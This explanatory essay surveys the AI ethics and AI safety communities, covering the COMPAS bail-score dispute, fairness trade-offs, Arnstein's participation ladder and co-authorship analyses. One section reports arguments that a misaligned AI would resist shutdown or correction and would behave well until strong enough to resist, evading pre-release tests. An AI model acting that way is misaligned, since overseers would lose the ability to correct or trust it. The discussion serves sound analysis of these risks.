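# Who takes part in debates on algorithmic fairness and long-term AI risk

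## The two debates and the people in them

Algorithmic fairness is the question of whether automated or computer-assisted decisions treat individuals and social groups justly. The term also refers to research on that question. Long-term AI risk means possible large-scale harm from AI more capable than today's, including loss of human control over it. The label "long-term" is customary, though some people now expect such harm within years. The most serious form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People have publicly debated both subjects since about 2014, often at different conferences and with different kinds of evidence.

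The research community focused on fairness, accountability and present harms is usually called AI ethics, and the one focused on controlling advanced AI and preventing catastrophe is usually called AI safety. Most people who stand to gain or lose from AI belong to neither community.

### A score at a bail hearing

In some American courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a computer-generated score that estimates the chance that police will arrest the defendant again after release. To build such a score, developers fit a statistical model to the records of many past defendants, linking features such as age and earlier arrests to later re-arrest. New defendants who resemble those whom police re-arrested get high scores.

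Such a model can predict well and still do harm. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) point out in *AI Development for the Public Interest* that accurate predictions do not in general ensure good outcomes when people act on them. One source of harm is the records. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, they arrest its residents more often for the same conduct, and the extra arrests raise those residents' scores.

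Andrus and colleagues describe two broad approaches to defining a fair score. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment, so somebody must decide what makes two defendants similar. Group fairness requires parity between groups, either in how often people get the favourable decision or in how often the score is wrong. Some of these criteria cannot be met at the same time, and the invented example that follows shows why.

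Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, and that police would re-arrest 500 in group A and 200 in group B. The score flags 500 people in A, 400 of them correctly, and 200 people in B, 160 of them correctly. In both groups, a flagged defendant has an 80% chance of re-arrest, and the score catches 80% of the people whom police would re-arrest. But it also flags 100 of the 500 people in A whom police would not re-arrest (20%), compared with 40 of the 800 such people in B (5%). A defendant whom police would not re-arrest is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

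Better programming does not remove the conflict. Write *p* for the share of a group whom police would re-arrest, *v* for the share of flags that prove right and *t* for the share of future re-arrests that the score catches. The rate of false alarms among harmless defendants is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

If *v* and *t* are equal across groups and *p* differs, the false-alarm rates must also differ, unless every flag is correct or none is. Someone therefore has to make a moral choice about which equality matters most. The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts, was about this kind of conflict.

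### Capable systems with the wrong aims

The central worry about long-term AI risk is that people will build very capable systems whose aims they cannot correct. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, makes the case in three steps. First, it is possible to build a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world. Second, developers can do so in the not-too-distant future. Third, unless they make sure that the machine's goals fit human values, it may develop very different goals and put them before human welfare.

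For the first step, Häggström, a mathematician who mostly works on the safety side, appeals to evolution. He argues that a crude search process produced human intelligence, and it would be odd if it had found the best possible design. The second step depends on estimates of timing, which still tended to run to decades in 2021. By 2024, many had fallen to less than ten years.

The third step rests on two ideas from Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a system could be brilliant and still do nothing but maximise the output of paperclips. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. A paperclip system makes no more paperclips once it is switched off, so staying on serves its goal, as do acquiring resources and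 keeping the goal unchanged. Correcting such a system is difficult because any attempt to change its goal is an obstacle to that goal. It might also behave well until it was strong enough to resist, so tests before release could miss the problem.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon dispute this reasoning, holding that a sufficiently intelligent machine should be able to work out that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that this confuses facts with values, because a machine might know what humans condemn without sharing their view. That reply seems right, but it shows only that a dangerous combination of intelligence and goals is possible, not how likely developers are to produce one. Häggström grants that nobody has proved the framework mathematically.

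The two communities disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), people in AI safety generally think that continued development will eventually make uncontrollable agents possible, while people in AI ethics think the probability is negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. Disputes about urgency, money and regulation follow from that difference. The evidence also differs. An auditor can count a bail score's false alarms, whereas the argument about loss of control was developed before anyone had built the kind of system it describes.

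### From 2014 to 2026

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both debates to technology ethics, the social study of science and technology, and safety engineering. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that more efficient machines bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer. In the 2000s, data-mining researchers began working on discrimination in data-driven systems, at about the same time as an online community interested in existential risk was forming.

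2014 is a convenient starting point because Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that year and a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning was founded in December. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists the workshop among the field's early institutions. Until then, philosophers and independent writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky had led the discussion of existential risk. Many machine-learning researchers joined them after 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the worry into a technical agenda. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists its five problems: harmful side effects, systems that score well by exploiting a badly specified reward, supervision of work too large or complex for people to check, safe exploration, and reliability in unfamiliar conditions. The Center for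 Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in August 2016. In January 2017, a conference at Asilomar in California produced principles that several thousand AI researchers signed.

On the fairness side, the news organisation ProPublica published its investigation of racial disparities in a pretrial score in 2016, when legal scholars were arguing that such systems could break anti-discrimination law. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, launched in November 2017, and *AI Safety* (2024) dates two annual conferences to 2018: FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). The field gained its standing from evidence about working systems. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 finding that the error rates of face-analysis software differed by skin type and sex, and a 2019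 study of a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care.

In 2022 AI safety received a large amount of money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, much of it through a fund that dissolved when the FTX exchange went bankrupt. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that survived the loss of his support and that governments began to listen to. Two open letters in the spring of 2023 then brought the community's dispute with AI ethics into the newspapers.

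Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences based on their titles and abstracts. In 2020 only 0.5% of accepted papers were about AI safety. By 2025 the share had reached 6.4%, slightly above that of AI ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7% and was 6.0% that year. By 2025 there was also an organization meant for both sides, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

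The linguist Emily Bender argued in a July 2023 essay, excerpted by OODA Loop, that calling the divide a schism wrongly implies the two debates were once a single field. Their separate beginnings in 2014 support this view.

### Two loose labels

The communities' names are poor guides to what their members do, and Bristow and colleagues examine them one by one. "Ethics" misleads because much of the concern with existential risk also comes from moral philosophy, notably effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with available resources. "Safety" misleads if it excludes biased policing, which affects the safety of the people police stop. "Near-term" is a poor label for discrimination, which will be around for a long time. Häggström would drop "long-term" because many experts think the decisive events may come this decade.

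Usage also changes quickly. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a founding research director at the UK government's AI safety institute, recalls that researchers adopted "AI safety" around 2015, partly to make worries about extinction respectable by grouping them with more ordinary problems such as self-driving car crashes. More recently, a researcher told the director about working on "alignment", the fit between a system's aims and people's, and not on "that crazy safety stuff". Five years earlier, the director writes, the researcher might have said the opposite. Some organisations have since changed "safety" to "security".

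*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That definition would cover the bail score, but it would also leave no short name for the narrower community, which is perhaps why the older usage persists.

Counting researchers gives a similar impression. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by whether their papers matched lists of safety keywords, ethics keywords or both. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27% were purely safety, 22% purely ethics and 51% mixed. The mixed figure is generous, since a single keyword from the other list is enough to count. But in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found that the two communities share research problems as well as vocabulary, including how to explain opaque models and how to learn what people value. They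 also found that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own, so anyone counting its papers must first decide which ones belong.

There are also more than two camps. Bristow and colleagues add accelerationists, who want faster development, and open-source developers, security specialists, investors and people in poorer countries. They note that concern about uncontrollable AI occurs on both the political left and right.

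### Parties and channels

Eight kinds of participant recur in both debates. They overlap, since a philosopher may work for a company and a researcher may also campaign.

| Party | Main channels |
|---|---|
| Academic researchers | Papers, conferences, open letters, expert advice |
| Company researchers | Design and testing of systems, company safety policies, papers, internal protest |
| Ethicists | Papers, ethics boards, statements of principle |
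| Policymakers | Laws, standards, public purchasing, invitations to comment |
| Campaign groups | Investigations, lawsuits, lobbying, petitions |
| Journalists | Reporting, choice of topics and of people to quote |
| Affected people | Complaints, appeals, lawsuits, testimony, protest |
| The wider public | Elections, opinion polls, consumer choices, citizens' panels |

Affected people are those who are subject to an AI system's decisions or exposed to its risks, whether or not they use it. A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen at random, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

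These channels differ greatly in reach. Staff at an AI company can change a system before anyone outside knows it exists. They also write the frameworks that set out which dangers require the company to act. According to Silva, companies design these frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. Most do not include discriminatory harm among those dangers, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do. AI safety also has its own channels, including web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes these as the community's way of recruiting members and spreading ideas.

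Affected people have the weakest position. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) lists three conditions for meaningful participation: people must know about the system, consent to it and have some agency over it. The defendant at the bail hearing may lack all three. With long-term AI risk, the affected people are everyone, including later generations, who cannot complain, sue or vote.

### Arnstein's ladder

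Participation, in the broad sense, means taking part in a debate or decision in any way, from answering a poll to casting a binding vote. Because the term covers so much, it needs a scale, and most writers on AI borrow one from American city planning. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) equates citizen participation with citizen power and ranks eight arrangements by how far citizens could determine the result. Arnstein drew on experience as chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods.

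The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are non-participation, since officials set out to win people over or to "cure" them. The next three are degrees of tokenism. Informing is a one-way flow of information from officials to citizens. Officials ask for opinions in consultation and give citizens advisory seats in placation, but they keep the decision in both cases. Only the top three rungs give citizens power. Citizens can negotiate in a partnership, hold most of the seats under delegated power, and manage the programme under citizen control.

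Arnstein strongly criticized consultation, especially surveys. Survey after survey had "documented" that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. But most of the mothers had answered without knowing their options, and might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free prepaid health insurance was possible.

AI offers many examples of the middle rungs of the ladder. A developer that publishes a transparency report about its model is informing people. A developer that surveys its users, or an agency that runs a one-off call for comments, is consulting them. *The urban right to AI* (2026) classes all of these as tokenistic because none gives anyone an enforceable right of influence. Power over the decision is much rarer. *The Right to AI* (2025) finds that AI practice usually leaves users at informing or consultation at best. A hypothetical example of delegated power is a county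 board on which residents and former defendants hold most of the seats, where the courts may use a bail score only if the board approves it.

Arnstein said at the time that the ladder was a simplification. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc, and hiring local people can give them a share in power or buy them off. *Going public* (2023), which applies the ladder to commercial AI laboratories, raises the question of whom a company means by "the public" when its products, unlike most neighbourhood plans, may affect many publics in many regions. For a bail score, one can at least name the county and the court, but decisions about long-term AI risk lie with several companies and governments at once, so no single board could control them.

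## Arguments for and against involving more people

Arnstein preferred the top rungs of the ladder, but that preference needs to be justified for AI. Its defenders argue that fairness involves value choices that mathematics cannot settle, that people exposed to a grave risk have a claim to a say in it, and that narrow groups miss what others know. A fourth argument is for involving ethicists in particular. Critics answer each of these arguments, and some reject wider participation altogether.

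### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* compared two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, who is Black, received a high risk score, while Vernon Prater, who is white and had a more serious record, received a low one. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. The scores came from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that uses 137 items drawn from defendants' answers and criminal records. ProPublica reported that Northpointe would not disclose the exact calculation.

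Two cases prove little. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters then obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the scores from before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Any score of 5 or more out of 10, which COMPAS labels medium or high, counted as a flag. These are the results for the Black and white defendants among 7,214 people with two years of records:

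| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share not flagged among those who did | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: share of flags that proved right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a flag meant much the same for everyone, since about six in ten flagged defendants reoffended in either group. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calls this property predictive parity and confirms that COMPAS has it. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but the gap in error rates remains at the cut-off of 7 that they preferred.

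ProPublica's reporters made a mistake in building their data file that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), so the base rates in the table are probably too high. Correcting the mistake also lowers the share of flags that prove right, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported stands.

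The false-alarm formula given earlier, which Chouldechova uses to explain the COMPAS figures, shows how both sides could be right. It can be derived by counting the people in a group of *N* with base rate *p*, where FPR, FNR and PPV stand for the last three rows of the table.

1. In the group, *pN* people will reoffend. The score misses a share FNR of them, so it correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN*.
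2. A share PPV of all flags prove right, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones.
3. The wrong flags all fall on the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of such people gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out. The result is the earlier formula in Chouldechova's terms:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

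Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, and only their base rates differ.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags (two for every three correct ones) | 200 | 120 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A county that wants the same false positive rate for both groups must make a tradeoff. If it lowers the first group's rate to 17% and keeps flags equally reliable for both groups, the score can identify only 26% of the first group's reoffenders, compared with 60% of the second's. If it wants to identify 60% in both groups, 78% of the flags in the first group must be correct, so a flag no longer indicates the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. That option also requires better information about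 the first group than the county may have. The county could instead raise the second group's rate to 40% by flagging another 160 people who would not reoffend, but this would equalize the rates without helping anyone.

In Broward County, most of the gap in false positive rates came from the difference in base rates. If the formula uses the error figures for all defendants and only the base rate changes, it gives false positive rates of 42% and 26%, not far from the 45% and 23% that ProPublica found.

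Returning to human judgment would not remove the conflict between fairness conditions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) examines three conditions for scores that estimate the probability of reoffending. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance in each group, reoffenders should have the same average score in each group, and so should non-reoffenders. The paper proves that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and that they can hold approximately only if one of those cases is close to true. The proof applies however the scores are produced, including when a judge estimates them.

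### Who should choose the measure

The argument for participation starts from the result that no realistic score can satisfy every fairness measure when base rates differ. Someone must therefore rank people's interests, and skill in statistics doesn't give anyone the authority to do that. Chouldechova accepts this step, calling fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". On this view, the choice belongs to the people it affects, or to a body that answers to them.

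The groups involved have conflicting interests. Wong writes in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that judges and parole officers mainly want reliable flags, while minority defendants want to be no more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Residents want protection from crime, and a rule that releases more defendants may free some who go on to commit violence.

The most serious objection is that asking people to choose between fairness measures offers them the wrong choice. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, since courts would still be locking people up for what they might do. Narayanan's other example is hiring software that scores video interviews. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors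 test whether the scores predict job performance. One product gave the same video a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf. If a vendor asked job applicants to choose a fairness measure for its software, they would be like the mothers in Arnstein's surveys, who chose playgrounds because nobody had mentioned health insurance.

Green (2021) makes a related criticism in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, arguing that the deadlock comes from an overly formal method, which compares outcomes at a single decision and ignores the social conditions behind the base rates. What happens after a flag also matters. Chouldechova points out that federal courts use a similar score to direct efforts at reducing risk, so a flag there may bring help. These objections broaden the question that a county should put to people, but they do little to show that people should not answer it.

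It is less clear who should answer on their behalf. Courts can hear a defendant harmed by a score, but only after the event and under existing law, and here judges also use the score. A legislature has a mandate to weigh false alarms against crime, but Wong worries that legislation changes slowly and protects listed characteristics such as race and sex, while an algorithm can disadvantage people through patterns that no statute covers. A direct vote would give the decision to residents, few of whom expect to stand before a bail judge. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against this kind of democracy, in which people look for the majority's true values and pressure minorities to go along. An ethicist could explain the options well but has no mandate to choose among them.

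Wong's solution comes from work on rationing health care by Norman Daniels and James Sabin, who also expected reasonable people to disagree permanently. Under this approach, a decision is legitimate if it meets four conditions. The decision-makers must publish it with their reasons, and the reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. People must be able to challenge the decision and have it revised. A regulator must enforce these three conditions, including on private companies. Wong adds that a company must explain in plain language who stands to gain and lose.

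The second condition is the weak one, because Daniels and Sabin leave "fair-minded" undefined. Wong therefore considers a stricter test, which favours the option most acceptable to the people who like it least. In bail decisions, those people might be harmless defendants in jail or the victims of someone a court released, and the test does not settle which of them has the stronger complaint. Even so, the four conditions suggest a sensible division of work, in which a legislature, or a board under its authority, would choose the measure publicly and courts would hear appeals.

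Much of this also applies to AI safety, where someone has to decide what counts as safe enough. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats that choice as political and proposes formal channels for dissent before, during and after it is made. At present, developers often make such choices without noticing. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe how developers train language models on people's preferences between answers, compress those preferences into a single number, and often discard the examples on which people disagreed. They tested four models on 91 prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement among the people affected or missing information. The models handled the difficulty properly in only 13.7% of the 364 responses. The prompt set is small and artificial, but averaging preferences does remove minority views before anyone can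 discuss them.

### A say for people at risk

The argument from risk is that imposing a serious risk on people without their agreement is wrong unless something justifies it. Advanced AI may impose such a risk on everyone, so everyone has a claim to a say in whether developers run it. This argument does not depend on any conflict between measures. Wong gives two versions. In one, each person must consent. In the other, which political theorists call the all-affected principle, people whom a decision significantly affects should take part in it, directly or through representatives. Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn* applies the same idea to ordinary uses of AI and argues that reshaping workplaces and public services requires "a legitimate mandate".

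Requiring consent is too strong, because it would give every person on earth a veto. It also overlooks the harm of not building. For example, an AI system might design a cure for a fatal disease and might also escape control. A healthy person may refuse the risk of building it, and a patient may equally refuse the risk of going without. If each has a veto, neither building the system nor leaving it unbuilt is permissible. Bail raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because every rule that protects defendants exposes someone else to risk. People still have a claim to be heard and counted along with others, whether they hope to benefit from AI or fear it.

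Future people are harder to include because they cannot take part, though they may have the most at stake. Some will live whatever happens, and today's decisions clearly affect them. Others will exist only if humanity survives, and philosophers disagree about whether failing to bring a person into existence wrongs anyone. Trustees could speak for later generations, but those generations could not correct or dismiss them. It is also unclear what the trustees should ask for, since someone who fears extinction would want them to argue for delay, while someone who expects great benefits from AI would want them to argue for speed.

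Even a worldwide vote would not fully authorise a gamble with humanity's future, because people not yet born could not take part. This is a reason for whoever decides to be cautious about irreversible steps, but it does not justify leaving the decision to AI companies, whose staff and shareholders represent future people no better than voters do.

### What narrow groups miss

Another argument for involving more people is that engineers working alone will overlook some dangers. A system's safety depends on the people and institutions that use it as well as on its design, and engineers know the design better than they know the setting. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made a similar argument in "AI safety on whose terms?" (*Science*, 2023). According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they find a purely technical agenda insufficient and ask developers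 to consider the values of many different groups.

Some arguments for involving more people draw on older technologies. According to a post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, engineers alone cannot design a safe car, because they need people who know how much force different human bodies can bear. *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites One Laptop per Child, the campaign to give cheap computers to children in poor countries, as a case where developers misjudged the intended users' needs because they had hardly asked them.

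This argument supports consulting more people, but not necessarily giving them a say in decisions. A car maker can learn about injuries by hiring a doctor, and a laptop designer can interview teachers, without giving either of them a vote. In November 2023 Lazar helped to organise a meeting between AI safety and fairness researchers. According to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), the participants came from industry and academia. One can favour including more kinds of expert in this way while opposing any public role.

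The two debates also differ in what outsiders know. A defendant knows that someone can lose their job after three days in jail, which no arrest record shows. Nobody has comparable experience of losing control of a superhuman system. But outsiders do know how institutions behave when something goes wrong, which is relevant to both debates. Data & Society also summarise an article by Heidy Khlaaf, who argues that a society unable to prevent today's algorithmic discrimination is badly prepared to trace and control larger risks. Outsiders' knowledge is therefore a strong reason to involve them in debates about bail scores, and a weaker reason to involve them in debates about long-term risk.

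### The case for ethicists

One argument for giving ethicists a say in these debates is that training and time improve people's reasoning about values. Ethicists have had both, so it seems their judgments should be better on average. The philosopher Peter Singer defended this view in "Moral Experts" (1972).

Expertise about fairness is hard to check. A forecaster's estimate of 60% can eventually be compared with court records, but they can't settle whether a 40% rate of false alarms is acceptable. Wong notes that philosophical traditions disagree deeply about what fairness is, and that by 2018 one researcher had counted 21 definitions of it for algorithms alone. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which they presented moral puzzles swayed professional philosophers about as much as it swayed other people. Quick verdicts on puzzles are a poor guide to how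 philosophers would do over months of work on a policy, but the result doesn't support letting them decide for everyone else.

Ethicists do not need superior moral insight to notice that a vendor has quietly chosen one kind of equality over another, explain whom the choice disadvantages and how, and test whether the stated reasons are consistent.

The other worry is that ethicists lend respectability to decisions that companies have already made. Narayanan argues that firms found fairness less threatening than structural reform, renamed it AI ethics or responsible AI, and reduced it to vague principles that they could satisfy with technical adjustments and self-regulation. The hiring vendors benefited from this, gaining good publicity from bias audits while nobody tested whether their products worked. An ethicist who joins after a company has decided to build, and who can neither publish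 nor delay anything, is likely to end up in the same position as those auditors. The usefulness of ethicists therefore depends heavily on the terms on which they work.

### Doubts about participation itself

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI. The demand, Himmelreich argues, has five faults:

- It rests on weak grounds, because the decisions in question do not all need democratic legitimation.
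- It duplicates the work of existing governing bodies.
- It uses up resources, which creates injustices of its own.
- It is morally short-sighted, since participants overlook problems too.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted it.

Himmelreich would rather make the agencies and officials who already decide more democratic.

The first objection fits a photo app better than a bail score, because people can decline the app, while the state uses the score in deciding whether to jail them. The second depends on whether existing bodies do their job, and Narayanan describes a Dutch case in which they failed badly. In the 2010s the authorities used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan thinks the victims of such systems lack, above all, an explanation and a working appeal. Consultation at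 the design stage would not have supplied either, so the case partly supports Himmelreich's preference for better administration.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend the demand to democratize AI. They argue that eight sceptical arguments against it look plausible but are misconceptions. They also concede that writers still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. This disagreement may explain some of the dispute, since a legislature that regulates bail scores and a residents' workshop are democratic in different senses.

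Other critics want citizens to have more power and think that participation often fails to provide it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call participation without such power "participation-washing" and distinguish three forms of participation. In participation as work, people improve a system without deciding anything about it, often unpaid and sometimes unknowingly, as when they label pictures to pass a website's security check. In participation as consultation, a company or city holds a few short workshops and then does what it wants. Participation as justice is a long-term partnership in which both sides benefit and share what they know.

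They give an economic explanation for why partnerships are rare. A software company profits by selling one product in many places at little extra cost, but a partnership has to start over in each place. As the product spreads, the contributions from a workshop in one city matter less. They recommend asking people for their consent to this kind of work, paying them, and keeping a public database of failed participation projects.

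In "Power to the People?" (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues see real promise in participation. One of their cases is a Māori broadcaster that built speech technology while keeping control of its community's recordings. But they warn that companies can co-opt participation and that people confuse it with inclusion. Adding someone's voice to a dataset includes that person without giving them any influence. "From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships" (2024) examines how the intermediaries who run participatory projects handle the imbalance of power between data scientists and everyone else. A skilled intermediary can help a group be heard, but someone else usually makes the decisions that follow.

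A more familiar objection is that most people know too little about AI, but many of the disputed decisions require only modest knowledge. Someone who understands that an algorithm will flag 40% of harmless people in one group and 17% in another can judge the trade-off without reading any code. Knowing the code may not help much. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that publishing an algorithm, or telling people what would have changed their result, can leave them dependent on experts. She calls instead for explanations that help the public scrutinise those in power.

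Public education so far does little to prepare people to take part in AI governance. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, examined four teaching frameworks, including those of UNESCO and the US Department of Labor. All four teach people to use AI well and check its output, but none deals substantially with taking part in its governance. The objection that the public lacks expertise is stronger for long-term risk, where experts disagree about whether the danger is real. A lay panel is unlikely to settle that disagreement, but it can say how much risk it would accept under each view.

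Participation is also slow. *The urban right to AI* reports on a two-year project in Montréal in which 30 community organisations helped produce 37,710 comparisons between images of public spaces. The researchers used these to adjust an image generator. In a later workshop, residents preferred the adjusted version in 700 judgments and the original in 300, and were neutral in the other 1,100. AI companies can release several models in two years. An essay from Publix notes that people often excuse technology companies' unilateral decisions by arguing that only these firms are fast and skilled enough to beat undemocratic rivals.

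An emergency may justify quick action, but that argument does not cover recurring decisions, such as which tests a model must pass before release. A public body can settle those in advance, and a company can then apply the rule as fast as it likes.

Organised interests are harder to deal with. An open invitation to comment favours those who can pay staff to reply, and unpaid workshops favour people with free time. Choosing participants by lot removes the advantage of having staff, and paying them reduces the advantage of having free time, but the organiser still picks the question and the speakers. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, accepts that powerful actors can co-opt participation but concludes that value choices should move from expert venues to democratic control. Closed decisions don't prevent capture either, because a company that decides alone is itself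 the best organised interest.

### Making participation traceable and enforceable

Critics of token participation agree that people contribute and afterwards nobody can say what changed. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes a participation ledger, a shared record that computers can read and auditors can check. It links each contribution to its effects in a series of steps. For example, if defendants told a county that its bail score penalises people who missed a court date because they had no transport, the ledger would link their complaint to any resulting changes.

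1. The ledger records the complaint as a contribution, along with how the county found the participants, what they consented to and what it paid them.
2. If the developer alters the score, the developer must enter the change and cite the complaint.
3. The developer pairs the change with a test that anyone can repeat, here perhaps a set of made-up defendants who differ only in their access to transport.
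4. The developer runs the test again on every later version, so that an update cannot silently undo the change.

Another device, the capability voucher, gives an authorised community representative the right to ask for a pause or set conditions on a function, for example after a new version has failed the test. There are also participation credits, which pay contributors when their work remains useful, such as when their test catches a fault years later.

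Mushkani checked the public documents of four participatory projects in urban planning to see what such a ledger would have to add. Three explained how they had recruited people, but only one stated what it paid them. None fully explained which contributions had led to which changes. These projects took participation seriously, so ordinary ones probably document less.

Mushkani acknowledges that the ledger has no legal force and has not been tried in a public service. The only check so far showed that the record format works. Mushkani also warns that a record linking people to complaints could expose them to retaliation, that credits could attract worthless contributions, and that an organisation could fill in every field while keeping all the power. A ledger makes token exercises easier to spot but does not stop a city from holding them.

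Enforcement has to come from somewhere else, and *The urban right to AI* proposes public purchasing. A city would buy a system only under a contract that gives auditors access, requires fresh approval after major changes and sets an end date. Residents would have a right to notice, documents they can understand and a means of redress. This could work for a bail score, because the county is the customer and can refuse to pay. A company that trains an advanced model on its own initiative has no such customer during training, when some of the gravest risks could already arise. Only a law or the company's own commitment could give outsiders the power to stop the training.

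## Who writes the research, and with whom

Researchers leave fuller records than anyone else in these debates, because papers list their authors, where they work and sometimes who funded them. Two recent studies use these records to measure how far apart AI ethics and AI safety are. Both report a wide gap, but their headline figures need careful reading. Other studies look at who belongs to each community and who funds it.

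### Counting co-authors

Roytburg and Miller's four-step analysis began with 102,329 papers published by twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine cover machine learning or language processing in general. The other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

1. They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "predictive policing". At least one term turned up in 11,831 papers.
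2. A language model read the titles and abstracts of those papers and rejected any whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
3. They scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list. They then combined the scores of each author's papers to sort authors into the purely safety, purely ethics and mixed groups mentioned earlier.
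4. They drew a link between any two people who had written a paper together, counting only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set.

The language model was needed because keywords also matched many unrelated papers. In a test on papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the safety keywords matched 41% of the unrelated papers and the ethics keywords 56%. The model did much better. Two people checked 120 of its decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

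The labels are still imprecise. The safety list includes "testing", "explainability" and "out-of-distribution", so a paper on whether an image classifier still works in fog could count as AI safety, although it has little to do with losing control of AI. Under the broader definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose, most of the ethics papers would count as AI safety too.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is a homophily of 83.1%, the share of links in their network that join members of the same group. The figure is 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors.

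### What the 83% counts

The overall figure is higher than both group figures because a link between a safety author and an ethics author counts once in the overall figure but lowers the figures for both groups. Together, the three percentages imply the following mix.

| Who the link joins | Links in every 100 |
|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 47 |
| Two ethics authors | 36 |
| One of each | 17 |

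Of these 100 links, 83 join people on the same side, with 47 between safety authors and 36 between ethics authors. The other 17 join a safety author to an ethics author.

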